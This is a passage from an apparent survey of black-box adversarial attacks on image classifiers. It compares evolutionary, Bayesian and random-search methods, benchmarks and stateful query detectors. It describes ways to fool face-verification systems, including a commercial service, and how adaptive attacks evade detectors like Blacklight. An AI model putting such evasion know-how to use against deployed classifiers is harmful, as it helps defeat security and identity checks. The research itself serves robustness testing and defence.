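For perturbations of the whole image, the strongest challenger to Square Attack was also a method that learns from its past queries. In a test by Cheng and colleagues on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Bayesian optimization without a substitute model led Square Attack by about 13 percentage points within 1,000 queries. A better schedule for Square Attack would probably not have closed that gap, since the schedule that Yatsura and colleagues learned gained about four points at the same budget.

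## Attacks that see only the label, and the cost of a query, 2019 to 2026

Square Attack and most of the Bayesian attacks need the classifier's scores, which a service can withhold. If a change lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.70 to 0.55, a score-based attack would keep the change and build on it. A label-only attack gets "dog" both times, so it can't tell this change from a useless one. Fitness stays flat until the label changes, so an evolutionary search has no basis for selecting one candidate over another.

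Label-only attacks usually start from a misclassified image and move it closer to the original, using the distance between the two as fitness. The attacker can calculate that distance without a query, and needs the classifier only to check that the label is still wrong. Alternatively, the attacker can stay within a fixed radius of the original, use each query to test whether a perturbation produces a wrong label, and hope that enough of them do.

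### Shrinking the change to a face

The attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that already fools the system. (Dong, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 survey, are a different group.) In the paper's main tests, the system decides whether two photos show the same person. A dodging attack starts from random noise and alters a photo so that it no longer matches the person it shows. An impersonation attack makes the photo match someone else, and starts from a photo of that other person.

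The optimizer is a (1+1) version of CMA-ES:

1. Draw a random change on a 45×45 grid for each colour channel, and set all but a twentieth of its 6,075 numbers to zero.
2. Enlarge the change to the size of the photo, add it to the current image, and move the result slightly towards the original photo.
3. Query the system. Keep the new image if it is closer to the original and still fools the system.
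4. After each success, update a diagonal covariance matrix. Numbers that changed a lot in successful steps then vary more, and step 1 picks them more often.

The move towards the original is essential because, with so many dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original photo. If the current image is 10 away from the original and the change has length 1, the new distance is √(10² + 1²) = 10.05, so the child is nearly always worse. Also moving 2% of the way back reduces the distance to √(9.8² + 1²) = 9.85.

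The table shows the typical change to a colour value, in steps of 1/255, for dodging attacks on the SphereFace network. The values are square roots of the mean squared errors that Dong and colleagues report.

| Queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 38.7 | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| OPT, which estimates gradients of the distance | 27.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
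| NES, adapted to labels | 95 | 50 | 40 | 22 |
| Evolutionary attack | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Dong and colleagues say that after 5,000 queries, their attack's distortion is about 30 times smaller than that of the next-best attack. This ratio compares squared changes, so the changes themselves are about six times smaller. By 100,000 queries, the boundary attack's distortion is nearly as small as theirs.

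The other attacks used their default settings, so the comparison doesn't separate the optimizer from the smaller search space. Tests of the attack's components do. These are mean squared errors after 10,000 queries for the same task:

| Version of the evolutionary attack | Error, in units of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Full resolution, no adaptation | 26 |
| With covariance adaptation | 24 |
| Also changing only some values at a time, picked evenly | 20 |
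| Picking those values by their variance | 17 |
| Also searching the 45×45 grid | 3.4 |

The changes to the optimizer cut the error by a third, and the coarser grid then cut the remaining error by four-fifths. Unlike in CMA-ES on tiles, the covariance matrix had enough updates to adapt. The attack adjusts its move towards the original so that about one child in five succeeds, giving about 2,000 updates in 10,000 queries. Each update replaces 0.1% of the matrix, so about 86% of the starting values are gone by the end. Even so, adapting the shape of the distribution reduced the error much less than searching a smaller space.

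Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial face-verification service run by Tencent, using ten pairs of photos and up to 10,000 queries for each pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they reduced to a yes or no. Their attack typically changed a photo by about 13 steps of 1/255, compared with 33 for the other two attacks that worked. On the networks they ran themselves, impersonation under the same query limit had needed a change of between 1 and 2 steps, so the service was harder to fool than those results suggested.

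### Restoring pixels

An attacker who wants to change few pixels can also start from an image that already gets the wrong label. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which mixes two images with an evolutionary algorithm. For a targeted attack, they are the original and a picture of the target class. Each candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 copies the corresponding pixel from the other picture.

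The attack uses a binary version of differential evolution. In each generation, it combines the best mask with two others picked at random, mutates a fraction of the 1s, and queries the network with the resulting image. If the new mask is fitter than the worst one, it replaces it. In one example, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels made the network label a traffic light a "street sign".

The one-pixel attack evolves coordinates and colours, so its search space grows with each pixel it may change. SparseEvo evolves masks whose length stays the same however many pixels change. It doesn't search for colours, but it can give a pixel only the colour at the same position in the other picture.

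Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier attack that greedily restores pixels to their original values. With a limited query budget, SparseEvo is about as successful as PGD adapted to the L0 norm. *SegPAR* (2026) points out that both SparseEvo and Pointwise must start from a successful attack. This is awkward in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, so *SegPAR* requires only that a set share of the attack succeeds.

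Greedy restoration may still be the better approach if the attack restores the right number of pixels at a time. Restoring large groups saves queries early on, when most of the changes are unnecessary, but later it nearly always brings back the correct label. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses the group sizes and the testing order. The attack keeps one candidate and accepts a restoration only if the label stays wrong.

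The method succeeded in 61% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 when changing 1% of each image, compared with 25% for SparseEvo and none for Pointwise. On ImageNet, with 0.5% of each image changed, it succeeded on 75.5% of images against ResNet-50 and 73.0% against a vision transformer. The baseline, apparently SparseEvo, succeeded on 29.0% and 15.5%.

Both attacks choose which parts of a second image to keep, but the better optimizer may not explain the whole difference in results. Zhou and colleagues let their attack restore one colour channel at a time. On ImageNet, 0.5% is 251 whole pixels or 753 single colour values, which could be spread over 753 pixels. Their attack also learns from one image to the next. In a separate test, the median number of changed values fell from 165 to 23 after the attack had run on 40 images. An attacker with only one image to alter would not get that benefit.

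### What can a surrogate learn from "no"?

Shukla and colleagues' label-only attack, from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, keeps its perturbations within a fixed radius. It scores a perturbation 0 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't. Otherwise it works much like their score-based attack, starting with five random perturbations and then choosing queries by expected improvement.

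It stops at the first 0, so every score that the surrogate ever sees is −1. The surrogate has a constant mean, which fits such data best at −1, and it then predicts −1 everywhere. The best score so far is also −1, so the formula for expected improvement reduces to

EI(θ) = s(θ) · φ(0) ≈ 0.40 · s(θ)

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction. The attack therefore picks whichever perturbation the surrogate is least certain about, which means one far from all the failures. Shukla and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the method avoids querying near points it has already tried. But the surrogate cannot learn which failures came close to success. It can't learn the length scale from identical answers either, so that has to come from prior assumptions.

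Spreading out the queries might help a little, because the pattern farthest from a failed one is roughly the same pattern with its signs reversed. If the failed pattern made the classifier more confident in the right answer, the reversed one may make it less confident. But random patterns in hundreds of dimensions are already far apart.

For L2 attacks, Shukla and colleagues searched over low-frequency waves, which produce smooth patterns. They compared their attack with the boundary attack and with Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction. They also ran Sign-OPT on the low-frequency waves. The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries. An L2 radius of 20 on ResNet-50 corresponds to changing every colour value by about 0.05.

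| | ResNet-50, radius 5 | ResNet-50, radius 10 | ResNet-50, radius 20 | Inception v3, radius 20 | VGG16, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Sign-OPT, low frequencies | 14.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| Bayesian, low frequencies | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% | 39.9% | 72.0% |

At radius 20, the smaller search space accounts for more than half of the Bayesian attack's lead over Sign-OPT on ResNet-50, and for nearly all of it on VGG16. The comparison also favours the Bayesian attack because Sign-OPT begins with a large change and uses most of a small query budget to shrink it. Shukla and colleagues say that with 50,000 to 100,000 queries, the other attacks can come close to the success rate theirs reaches with 1,000.

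On ResNet-50, the Bayesian attack's successes took an average of 55 to 64 queries, depending on the radius. With an average of 55, at most 11% of them can have needed 500 queries or more. The attack therefore succeeds quickly on some images and gains little from the rest of its budget, as one would expect if most successes came from random smooth patterns. The smooth structure does matter, because the success rate at radius 20 fell from 66.7% to 33.3% when Shukla and colleagues replaced the waves with random vectors. They did not try random mixtures of the waves without a surrogate, which would settle whether random smooth patterns account for most of the successes.

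Their L-infinity results give a rough idea of how much access to scores helps an attack. On ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.05, the label-only attack succeeded on 67.5% of images with 1,000 queries, not far below the 74.2% that their score-based attack reached with 200. On Inception v3, where scores seem to have helped much more, the rates were 44.3% and 81.6%.

### Turning yes or no into a distance

*BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2023) searches for a direction in which the label changes after a short distance. It generates a noise pattern, in the main version procedural noise with three settings, and scales it up until the label changes. The surrogate learns from the distance at which this happens, modeling it as a function of the settings.

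Each distance takes several queries. Suppose the attack increases the size of the pattern in steps of 4 and the label first changes at 12. The boundary lies between 8 and 12, and four more queries, each halving the interval, locate it to within 0.25. Seven queries have produced one number, but it is a number that shows how close the pattern came. (The printed algorithm moves the wrong end of the interval after each test, which must be a misprint.)

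Zhang and Yu compared their attack with score-based Bayesian attacks that use the same noise generators. With procedural noise, 300 queries and a radius of 16/255, their attack succeeded on 84% of images and the score-based attack on 89%. With a 48-dimensional generator based on enlarging a small image, the rates were 29% and 51%. Losing the scores therefore reduced success much more in the larger search space, where the surrogate needs more data and each measurement uses several queries.

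The choice of generator mattered even more. With the same optimizer, success ranged from 26% for one type of enlarged image to 87% for Perlin noise. Random settings might have done nearly as well as the surrogate, as with Co and colleagues' score-based version, but Zhang and Yu do not report that comparison.

Zhang and Yu say that their attack converges within 200 queries, while leading label-only attacks need over 15,000 for equally small perturbations. Their own comparison stops at 1,000 queries, and they cite the paper that introduced one of the rival attacks for the larger figure. Converging this early also has a drawback, since adjusting three settings soon stops making the perturbation smaller. They suggest finishing with a gradient-based method.

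### What a query costs

Query budgets stand in for money, time and the risk of detection. The first two are easy to estimate for a hypothetical service that charges $1 per 1,000 queries and allows one per second:

| Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.20 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | $1 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | $10 | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | $100 | 28 hours |

At these rates, an attacker altering only one image would hardly care whether it took 200 queries or 1,000. The difference matters to someone who wants to alter thousands of images, or when each query is slow or risky, as with driving simulators and spam filters. It also matters if the service watches for attacks, because thousands of almost identical images are conspicuous.

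### Detecting repeated queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for sequences of similar queries instead of judging each image alone. It trained a network to measure similarity and easily detected the leading attacks of the time. Such detectors usually store features of past queries and compare each new query with them, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service can reject the query or ban the account.

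*Blacklight* (2020) criticized the 2019 detector for resetting itself after each detection, which meant that it caught only a small share of an attack's queries and that a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. *Blacklight* introduced its own detector, which reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

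Attackers who take the detector into account do better. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks can adjust their steps to keep queries just different enough from one another to avoid detection. It also finds that comparing queries one pair at a time produces false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that known label-only attacks can bypass Blacklight. It also gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that are nearly identical. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate customers.

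The 2026 paper also describes a detector that looks for accounts whose queries often leave the classifier almost undecided between two classes. The service can check this even if it returns only labels. Attacks that shrink a change, such as Dong and colleagues', should be especially easy to detect this way, because they spend most of their queries close to the decision boundary. An attack that tries full-strength patterns at a fixed radius is less likely to query near the boundary, but its queries are all variations on one image.

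### One query per image

An attack can also avoid near-duplicates by spreading its queries over different images. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) used CMA-ES and the classifier's scores to find one universal perturbation for many images. The attack tests each candidate on a batch of images it has not used before. Some batches are harder than others, so the candidates' scores are noisy. CMA-ES tolerates this noise partly because it uses only the ranking of those scores.

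For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the pattern is a 3×3 block of pixels repeated across the image. The block has 27 numbers, so CMA-ES has 378 covariance entries to estimate, far fewer than on a fine grid of tiles. With 40,000 queries at a radius of 0.05, the patterns fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of new images, DenseNet-161 on 72% and Inception v3 on 22%. A version that estimated gradients from two queries per image fooled the same models on 71%, 64% and 46%.

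Targeted attacks were far more expensive. CMA-ES needed 40 million queries to make ResNet-50 label 21% of images "ocarina", which would take 463 days at one query per second. Willmott and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical. They also say that they had about 14 million extra images available, so the attack must have reused images or altered them. Estimating gradients raised the rate to 44% with a tenth of the queries. (The abstract gives 66% for this method on ImageNet, but the results table shows at most 52%, and the higher figure matches the average for MNIST.)

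The untargeted attack seems to need few queries per image once an attacker reuses the result. Spread over 10,000 images, 40,000 queries come to four per image, none of them repeated. Willmott and colleagues measured how often the patterns worked but did not test the attack against a detector. It is also unclear whether an attacker needs the search at all. In Co and colleagues' tests, a typical random Perlin pattern, which takes no queries to generate, fooled Inception v3 about twice as often as the CMA-ES pattern did, though at a radius about a quarter larger.

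## Optimizers compared on the same task, 2021 to 2026

A new attack usually comes with its own search space and optimizer, so most published comparisons change both at once. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that even the BlackboxBench benchmark leaves the optimizer's effect under-explored. Their experiment is one of the few that change only the optimizer and keep the search space fixed.

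### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would run several optimizers in each of several search spaces, because an optimizer that does best in one space may have no advantage in another. Against an adversarially trained network, for example, Meunier and colleagues' optimizers performed almost equally well on large tiles but differed by up to 8.5 percentage points on single pixels. The test might compare random search, a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimization on single pixels, tiles, corners, and a space learned from a substitute network.

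The test also needs two simple baselines. Independent random patterns show how often the network fails without any search, and random search shows how much feedback adds. The benefit of using a population, a covariance matrix or a surrogate is only the improvement over random search.

Every run should use the same images, radius, loss, budget and starting pattern. Copying another optimizer's results from an earlier paper is risky even when the conditions look identical. Three groups ran NES on Inception v3 at a radius of 0.05 with 10,000 queries per image. It failed on 22.2% of images for Ilyas and colleagues, 19.7% for Moon and colleagues, and 13.2% for Wang. Variation this large from differences in code and test images could easily reverse the ranking of two optimizers with similar results.

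The sample must also be large enough. If an attack's true success rate is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 images and 13 points with 20. Zheng and colleagues checked their sample by drawing five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class. Individual images gave very different results, but the ranking of the attacks was the same in all five sets.

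Running the full grid would be practical. Testing five optimizers in four spaces, with 1,000 images and 10,000 queries per image, would take at most 200 million queries per network. A computer that classifies 1,000 images per second would finish in a little over two days, plus the optimizers' own computing time. An ordinary Gaussian process would be too slow at 10,000 queries per image, so it would need a separate comparison with fewer queries.

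### Three evolutionary methods on one pixel

Every candidate in a one-pixel attack consists of the same five variables, so the search space is easy to keep fixed. *A Comparative Analysis of Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks* (Clare, Marques and Correia, 2024) compared genetic algorithms, differential evolution and CMA-ES on CIFAR-10.

A design like this can rank the three optimizers on a search over five variables, but the ranking may not hold in larger spaces. CMA-ES has only 15 separate covariance entries to learn here, compared with 28 million on a 50×50 grid of colour tiles. Once several optimizers find nearly all the vulnerable pixels, only their query counts can distinguish them. The baseline they should beat is a simple sweep of eight extreme colours at every position.

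### BlackboxBench compares whole attacks

Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks in a common codebase. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks under the L2 and L-infinity norms, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Attacks that also used a substitute network did better than either. Of these, MCG came first overall, with P-RGF close behind. The best label-only attack, CISA, also uses a substitute. Extra information about the target therefore seems to have helped more than any particular search method.

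Random-search attacks performed well without a substitute model. They formed a separate group that needed fewer queries than the gradient estimators in untargeted label-only attacks on ResNet-50 under the L-infinity norm.

An attacker can use these rankings to choose a program, but they don't show why it works. Square Attack and SignHunter differ both in the changes they try and in how they use the classifier's answers, so a gap between their results could come from either. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, which may have put those attacks at a disadvantage.

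The benchmark's code divides each query-based attack into four parts: choosing a starting point, querying the network, generating a change, and deciding whether to accept it. Researchers could use this code to run a better experiment, swapping parts between attacks to measure how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues tested combinations only for transfer attacks, in 98 pairs.

The benchmark's strongest targeted transfer attack, "Bayesian Attack", fine-tunes a substitute network and samples different versions of its weights. Despite its name, it does not use Bayesian optimization.

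Wang's smaller comparison has the same limitation, and it also shows that the ranking of attacks can depend on the target model. ZO-signSGD, which estimates a gradient and uses only its signs, failed on more images than the bandit attack did against Inception v3 (10.6% vs. 8.4%), but on fewer against VGG16 (2.2% vs. 4.6%).

### Adversarial training changes the ranking

Djilani and colleagues concentrated on adversarially trained networks. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a radius of 4/255, or about 0.016. The table gives success rates against three of these networks, from the weakest to one of the strongest.

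| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, full access | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip, labels only | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | 4.06% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 2.36% | 2.83% | 1.26% |

TREMBA and BASES, which both use substitute networks, were among the strongest attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with success rates of 89.56% and 81.08%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded more than four times as often as either of them, and even SignFlip, which uses only the classifier's output labels, did slightly better than both.

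TREMBA did poorly despite having about 4,000 queries per image to Square Attack's 1,000. Quadrupling TREMBA's budget raised its success rate on the robust ResNet-50 only from 3.56% to 5.24%. BASES sent the target only about 20 queries per image and did most of its computation on the substitutes. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled BASES's budget, they added computation on the substitutes but no queries to the target, so that test does not show the effect of more queries.

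Square Attack also fooled only 37% as many images as AutoAttack on ResNet-50, and a third as many on Swin-L. Its random search therefore missed adversarial examples for most of the images that AutoAttack fooled. A larger query budget would probably narrow the gap, since AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, normally gives it 5,000 queries.

One part of the study changes the search space while keeping the optimizer. TREMBA runs NES in a low-dimensional space that a generator network learns from the substitutes. Djilani and colleagues replaced the undefended substitutes with adversarially trained ones:

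| TREMBA's success rate | Undefended substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 4.06% | 10.58% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.25% | 4.40% |

With the same optimizer, a search space learned from robust substitutes more than doubled TREMBA's success rate on the two robust networks but made it less effective on the undefended one. A learned space can therefore greatly reduce an attacker's searching, but only if the substitutes resemble the target. Even with robust substitutes, TREMBA did only about half as well as Square Attack on the robust networks.

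### Seven optimizers on pixel noise

Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimizers in an untargeted, score-based attack that can change every pixel value independently. They tested a genetic algorithm, basic differential evolution (DE), and three versions of DE that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE). They also tested INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages, and Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves candidates towards positions based on the three best. All seven used the default settings in mealpy, a Python library of optimizers.

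Each optimizer had 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds, or about 250,000 queries. It maximized

−log p_y(x + δ) − α‖δ‖²

where p_y is the probability of the true class and α sets the penalty on the size of the perturbation. (The published scores fit a penalty on ‖δ‖ itself and not on its square. At α = 100 and a radius of 0.2, the genetic algorithm's noise had an average L2 size of about 5.6, and its average objective was about −579. A squared penalty would have put the objective near −3,100.)

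Every CIFAR-10 success rate is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet rate a multiple of 1/20, so the experiment apparently covered 77 and 20 images. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but they do not explain how they combined them. These are the CIFAR-10 rates at a radius of 0.2:

| Optimizer | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 75.3% | 63.6% |
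| DE | 59.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| JADE | 54.5% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SADE | 55.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| SHADE | 55.8% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| INFO | 53.2% | 53.2% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Grey Wolf | 10.4% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.2% |

The genetic algorithm has the highest success rate in the table, but its lead depends on the penalty. It beats Grey Wolf by 35 points at α = 0.1 and trails it by almost 16 at α = 100, where the penalty is so large that the objective mainly rewards shrinking the noise. INFO reached the best average objective at α = 100 but had the lowest success rate in fooling the classifier.

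### Successes in the first round

Without a penalty, the column for the first success lists "1.0 ± 0.0" for nearly every success on both datasets. This column almost certainly counts rounds, although Zarzecki and Arabas describe it as a number of queries. If it counted queries, DE's first perturbation would have fooled the network on 46 of the 77 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2, and the remaining quarter of a million perturbations would all have failed on the other images. If it counts rounds, DE succeeded within about the first 500 candidates or not at all.

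The size of the noise shows how little the optimizers had searched. They start from values drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, which have a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or 0.115 at this radius. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations averaged 0.111, almost the same as the starting noise. DE's averaged 0.138, which is too large for the starting population, so the first round must include at least one update. Grey Wolf's averaged 0.066, about the size of the average of three random patterns, which partly cancel.

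Grey Wolf probably did poorly because its first update seems to have weakened the noise before the first recorded test, whereas DE strengthened it. Most of the other successes without a penalty seem to be due to random noise that had been updated at most once. A baseline of 500 or 1,000 random patterns would have settled the question, but the study does not include one.

A penalty on perturbation size raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 57.1% to 97.4%, which is harder to explain. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that the penalty pulls the population towards perturbations that are both smaller and successful, but the algorithm's noise averaged 0.111 with and without it.

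The runs without a penalty seem to have had a problem. Their objective was −log p_y, and the genetic algorithm's best value averaged 1.69. With α = 0.1, its best objective averaged 2.63 after a penalty of about 0.6, so −log p_y must have been about 3.2. A search that maximized only −log p_y should not have done so much worse on it than one that also had to limit the noise. The runs without a penalty may have stopped or stalled after the first round.

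If so, the column for α = 0.1 better shows what the genetic algorithm can do. There it fooled the classifier on 75 images instead of 44, after an average of 4.2 rounds, or roughly 2,100 queries. Selection therefore probably did help, although the comparison still doesn't include random search with the same budget. The algorithm's lead over SHADE is only six images.

The radius of 0.2 also makes the task easy, since it is more than six times the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10. At 0.01, about a third of 8/255, no optimizer succeeded on more than four of the 77 CIFAR-10 images or on any of the 20 ImageNet images. The ImageNet attacks targeted a ResNet-18, whereas Moon and colleagues' block search had fooled Inception v3 on 81.3% of images at the same radius with only 10,000 queries. The networks differ, but a gap that large suggests that independent pixel noise is a poor search space for general-purpose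 optimizers. Zarzecki and Arabas did not test tiles or include Square Attack.

### Does an attack need a global optimizer?

Zarzecki and Arabas wrote mainly for researchers who design global optimizers, which look for the best solution in the whole search space instead of stopping at the nearest peak. Standard test functions for these optimizers usually have at most 100 inputs, or about 1,000 in the large-scale versions. An attack has 3,072 inputs for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image, so attacks could serve as harder tests.

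The researchers argue that the problem calls for global optimization because it has many local optima. They tested this with a local search that starts with no perturbation. The search brightens one random pixel value at a time, keeping each change that does not lower the objective, until the label changes. It then reduces each changed value as far as possible while keeping the label wrong. Different random seeds gave different perturbations, which the researchers take as evidence of many local optima.

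The test would give the same answer for a problem with only one local minimum. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label changes when δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 1. One run might reach (0.8, 0.3) and trim it to just over (0.7, 0.3), while another might reach (0.4, 0.7) and trim it to just over (0.3, 0.7). Yet the only local minimum is the smallest solution, at (0.5, 0.5). The runs end in different places because the search stops at the boundary and then adjusts one pixel at a time.

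Neural networks have many local optima, but those that Mądry and colleagues found were almost equally high, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached. An attacker also needs only a perturbation that changes the label, not the best one. Square Attack never accepts a worse candidate, yet it fools undefended ImageNet networks on almost every image.

Zheng and colleagues offer another reason why black-box attacks fail where PGD succeeds. They traced the paths that PGD and NES took on easy, medium and hard images, and concluded that PGD does better because it computes the right direction, while NES has to estimate it. Their plots reduce the paths to two dimensions, which can distort them, but the explanation is plausible because both methods climb locally and differ in how well they know the direction. Comparing Zarzecki and Arabas's local search with the seven optimizers, on the same budget,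 would have directly tested whether global search is needed.

### What each design can show

Meunier and colleagues came closest to testing every combination of optimizer and tile size, running several optimizers on several tile sizes. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead varied the changes that Square Attack proposes.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
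| Meunier and colleagues | Optimizer, tile size | Images, radius | How optimizers rank on tiles, and how tile size affects the ranking |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Proposed changes, starting pattern | Rule for accepting a change | How much the squares add to random search |
| Clare, Marques and Correia | Three evolutionary optimizers | One-pixel search space | How the three rank over five numbers |
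| Zheng and colleagues | Whole attacks | Images, networks, code | Which attacks are strongest, but not which part makes them strong |
| Wang | Four whole attacks | Images, radius, budget | How the four rank on undefended networks |
| Djilani and colleagues | Whole attacks, TREMBA's substitutes | Images, radius | How adversarial training changes the ranking, and how much a learned space depends on the substitutes |
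| Zarzecki and Arabas | Seven optimizers, radius, penalty | Pixel noise, population size, number of rounds | How default settings cope with pixel noise, but not whether they beat random search |

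## How the examples found differ from those that gradients find

One way to test whether two attacks find the same kind of adversarial example is to train a network to resist one attack and then try the other on it. Comparing success rates is not enough, because two attacks could each fool a network on 80% of images and still exploit different weaknesses.

### Few-pixel attacks on a PGD-trained network

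Vargas and Su suggested that a network open to the usual attacks might resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with two score-based attacks. Their few-pixel attack extends the one-pixel attack to as many as th pixels. Their threshold attack can change all 3,072 values in the image, but each by at most th steps of 1/255. They ran both with CMA-ES on 100 images, against an ordinary ResNet and one trained on PGD examples:

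| Success rate of CMA-ES | th = 1 | th = 3 | th = 5 | th = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, ordinary network | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Few pixels, PGD-trained network | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% |
| All pixels, ordinary network | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| All pixels, PGD-trained network | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |

Adversarial training gave substantial protection against small changes to every pixel but no clear protection against large changes to a few pixels. Both attacks used CMA-ES, so the difference must come from the type of change. Kotyan and Vargas also attribute it to the type of change, since the PGD examples used in training were made under an L-infinity limit.

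They also compared CMA-ES with differential evolution under each norm. On the ordinary ResNet, differential evolution did better with one or three pixels. CMA-ES did better in every comparison on the threshold attack, which has a much larger search space. The largest gap was on CapsNet, a network with an unusual architecture. At th = 10, differential evolution fooled it on 23% of images and CMA-ES on 97%. A tester who had used only differential evolution would have thought CapsNet robust to small changes, because the search missed most of the adversarial examples that CMA-ES found.

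*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) reports a similar effect on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Of CMA-ES, NES and the (1+1) strategy, only CMA-ES found good attacks with very small perturbations.

For about 17% of images, only one of Kotyan and Vargas's two attacks fooled the ordinary ResNet at th = 10, although the attacks had almost equal success rates. Some of this may be chance, because CMA-ES is random and two runs of the same attack could also fool the network on somewhat different images. The paper doesn't report a repeat run.

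In a separate test, the threshold attack also did better than a gradient attack, fooling the ordinary ResNet on 77% of images at th = 5, while PGD fooled it on 55% at a radius of 8/255. But a well-run PGD attack fools an undefended network on nearly every image, so the 55% suggests that PGD was badly configured.

Kotyan and Vargas (2022) acknowledge in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, a later version of the paper, that their two tests leave out attacks that rotate or shift the image.

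### Gradient attacks on a few pixels

PGD examples and few-pixel examples clearly differ, but gradients might find the few-pixel kind if they had the same limit. The difficulty, as the comparisons with Sparse-RS suggested, is choosing which pixels to change. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel to change and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attack updates p as PGD would. For the mask, it gives every pixel a score, moves the scores along the gradient, and selects the pixels with the highest scores. Small changes to the scores often leave the selection the same. If the selection stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack still hasn't succeeded, it resets the scores to random values.

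One version of Sparse-PGD updates the colours of only the selected pixels, and the other updates the colours of all pixels. The table shows the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change 20 pixels. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the result of the better version for each network. Sparse-RS, the random-search attack, needs only the network's scores, while the other two attacks use gradients.

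| Accuracy of network | No attack | Sparse-RS | Older PGD for few pixels | Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 87.4% | 6.1% | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 89.8% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 5.8% |
| Trained against L1 attacks | 80.7% | 25.0% | 39.8% | 17.9% |
| Trained on Sparse-PGD examples | 84.5% | 36.2% | 78.0% | 75.3% |

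The second row confirms Kotyan and Vargas's result on a much larger test set. It also shows that a gradient-based search can find the weakness. Sparse-PGD did almost as well as Sparse-RS on that network and better on the next two. The older version of PGD had the same access to gradients but did much worse, so some of Sparse-RS's earlier lead over gradient attacks probably came from how those attacks chose pixels.

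Gradients had a larger advantage when the changed pixels had to form a shape. When the attacks could change one row of pixels, an extended version of Sparse-RS reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 22.5%, while the gradient-based Sparse-PGD reduced it to 1.0%.

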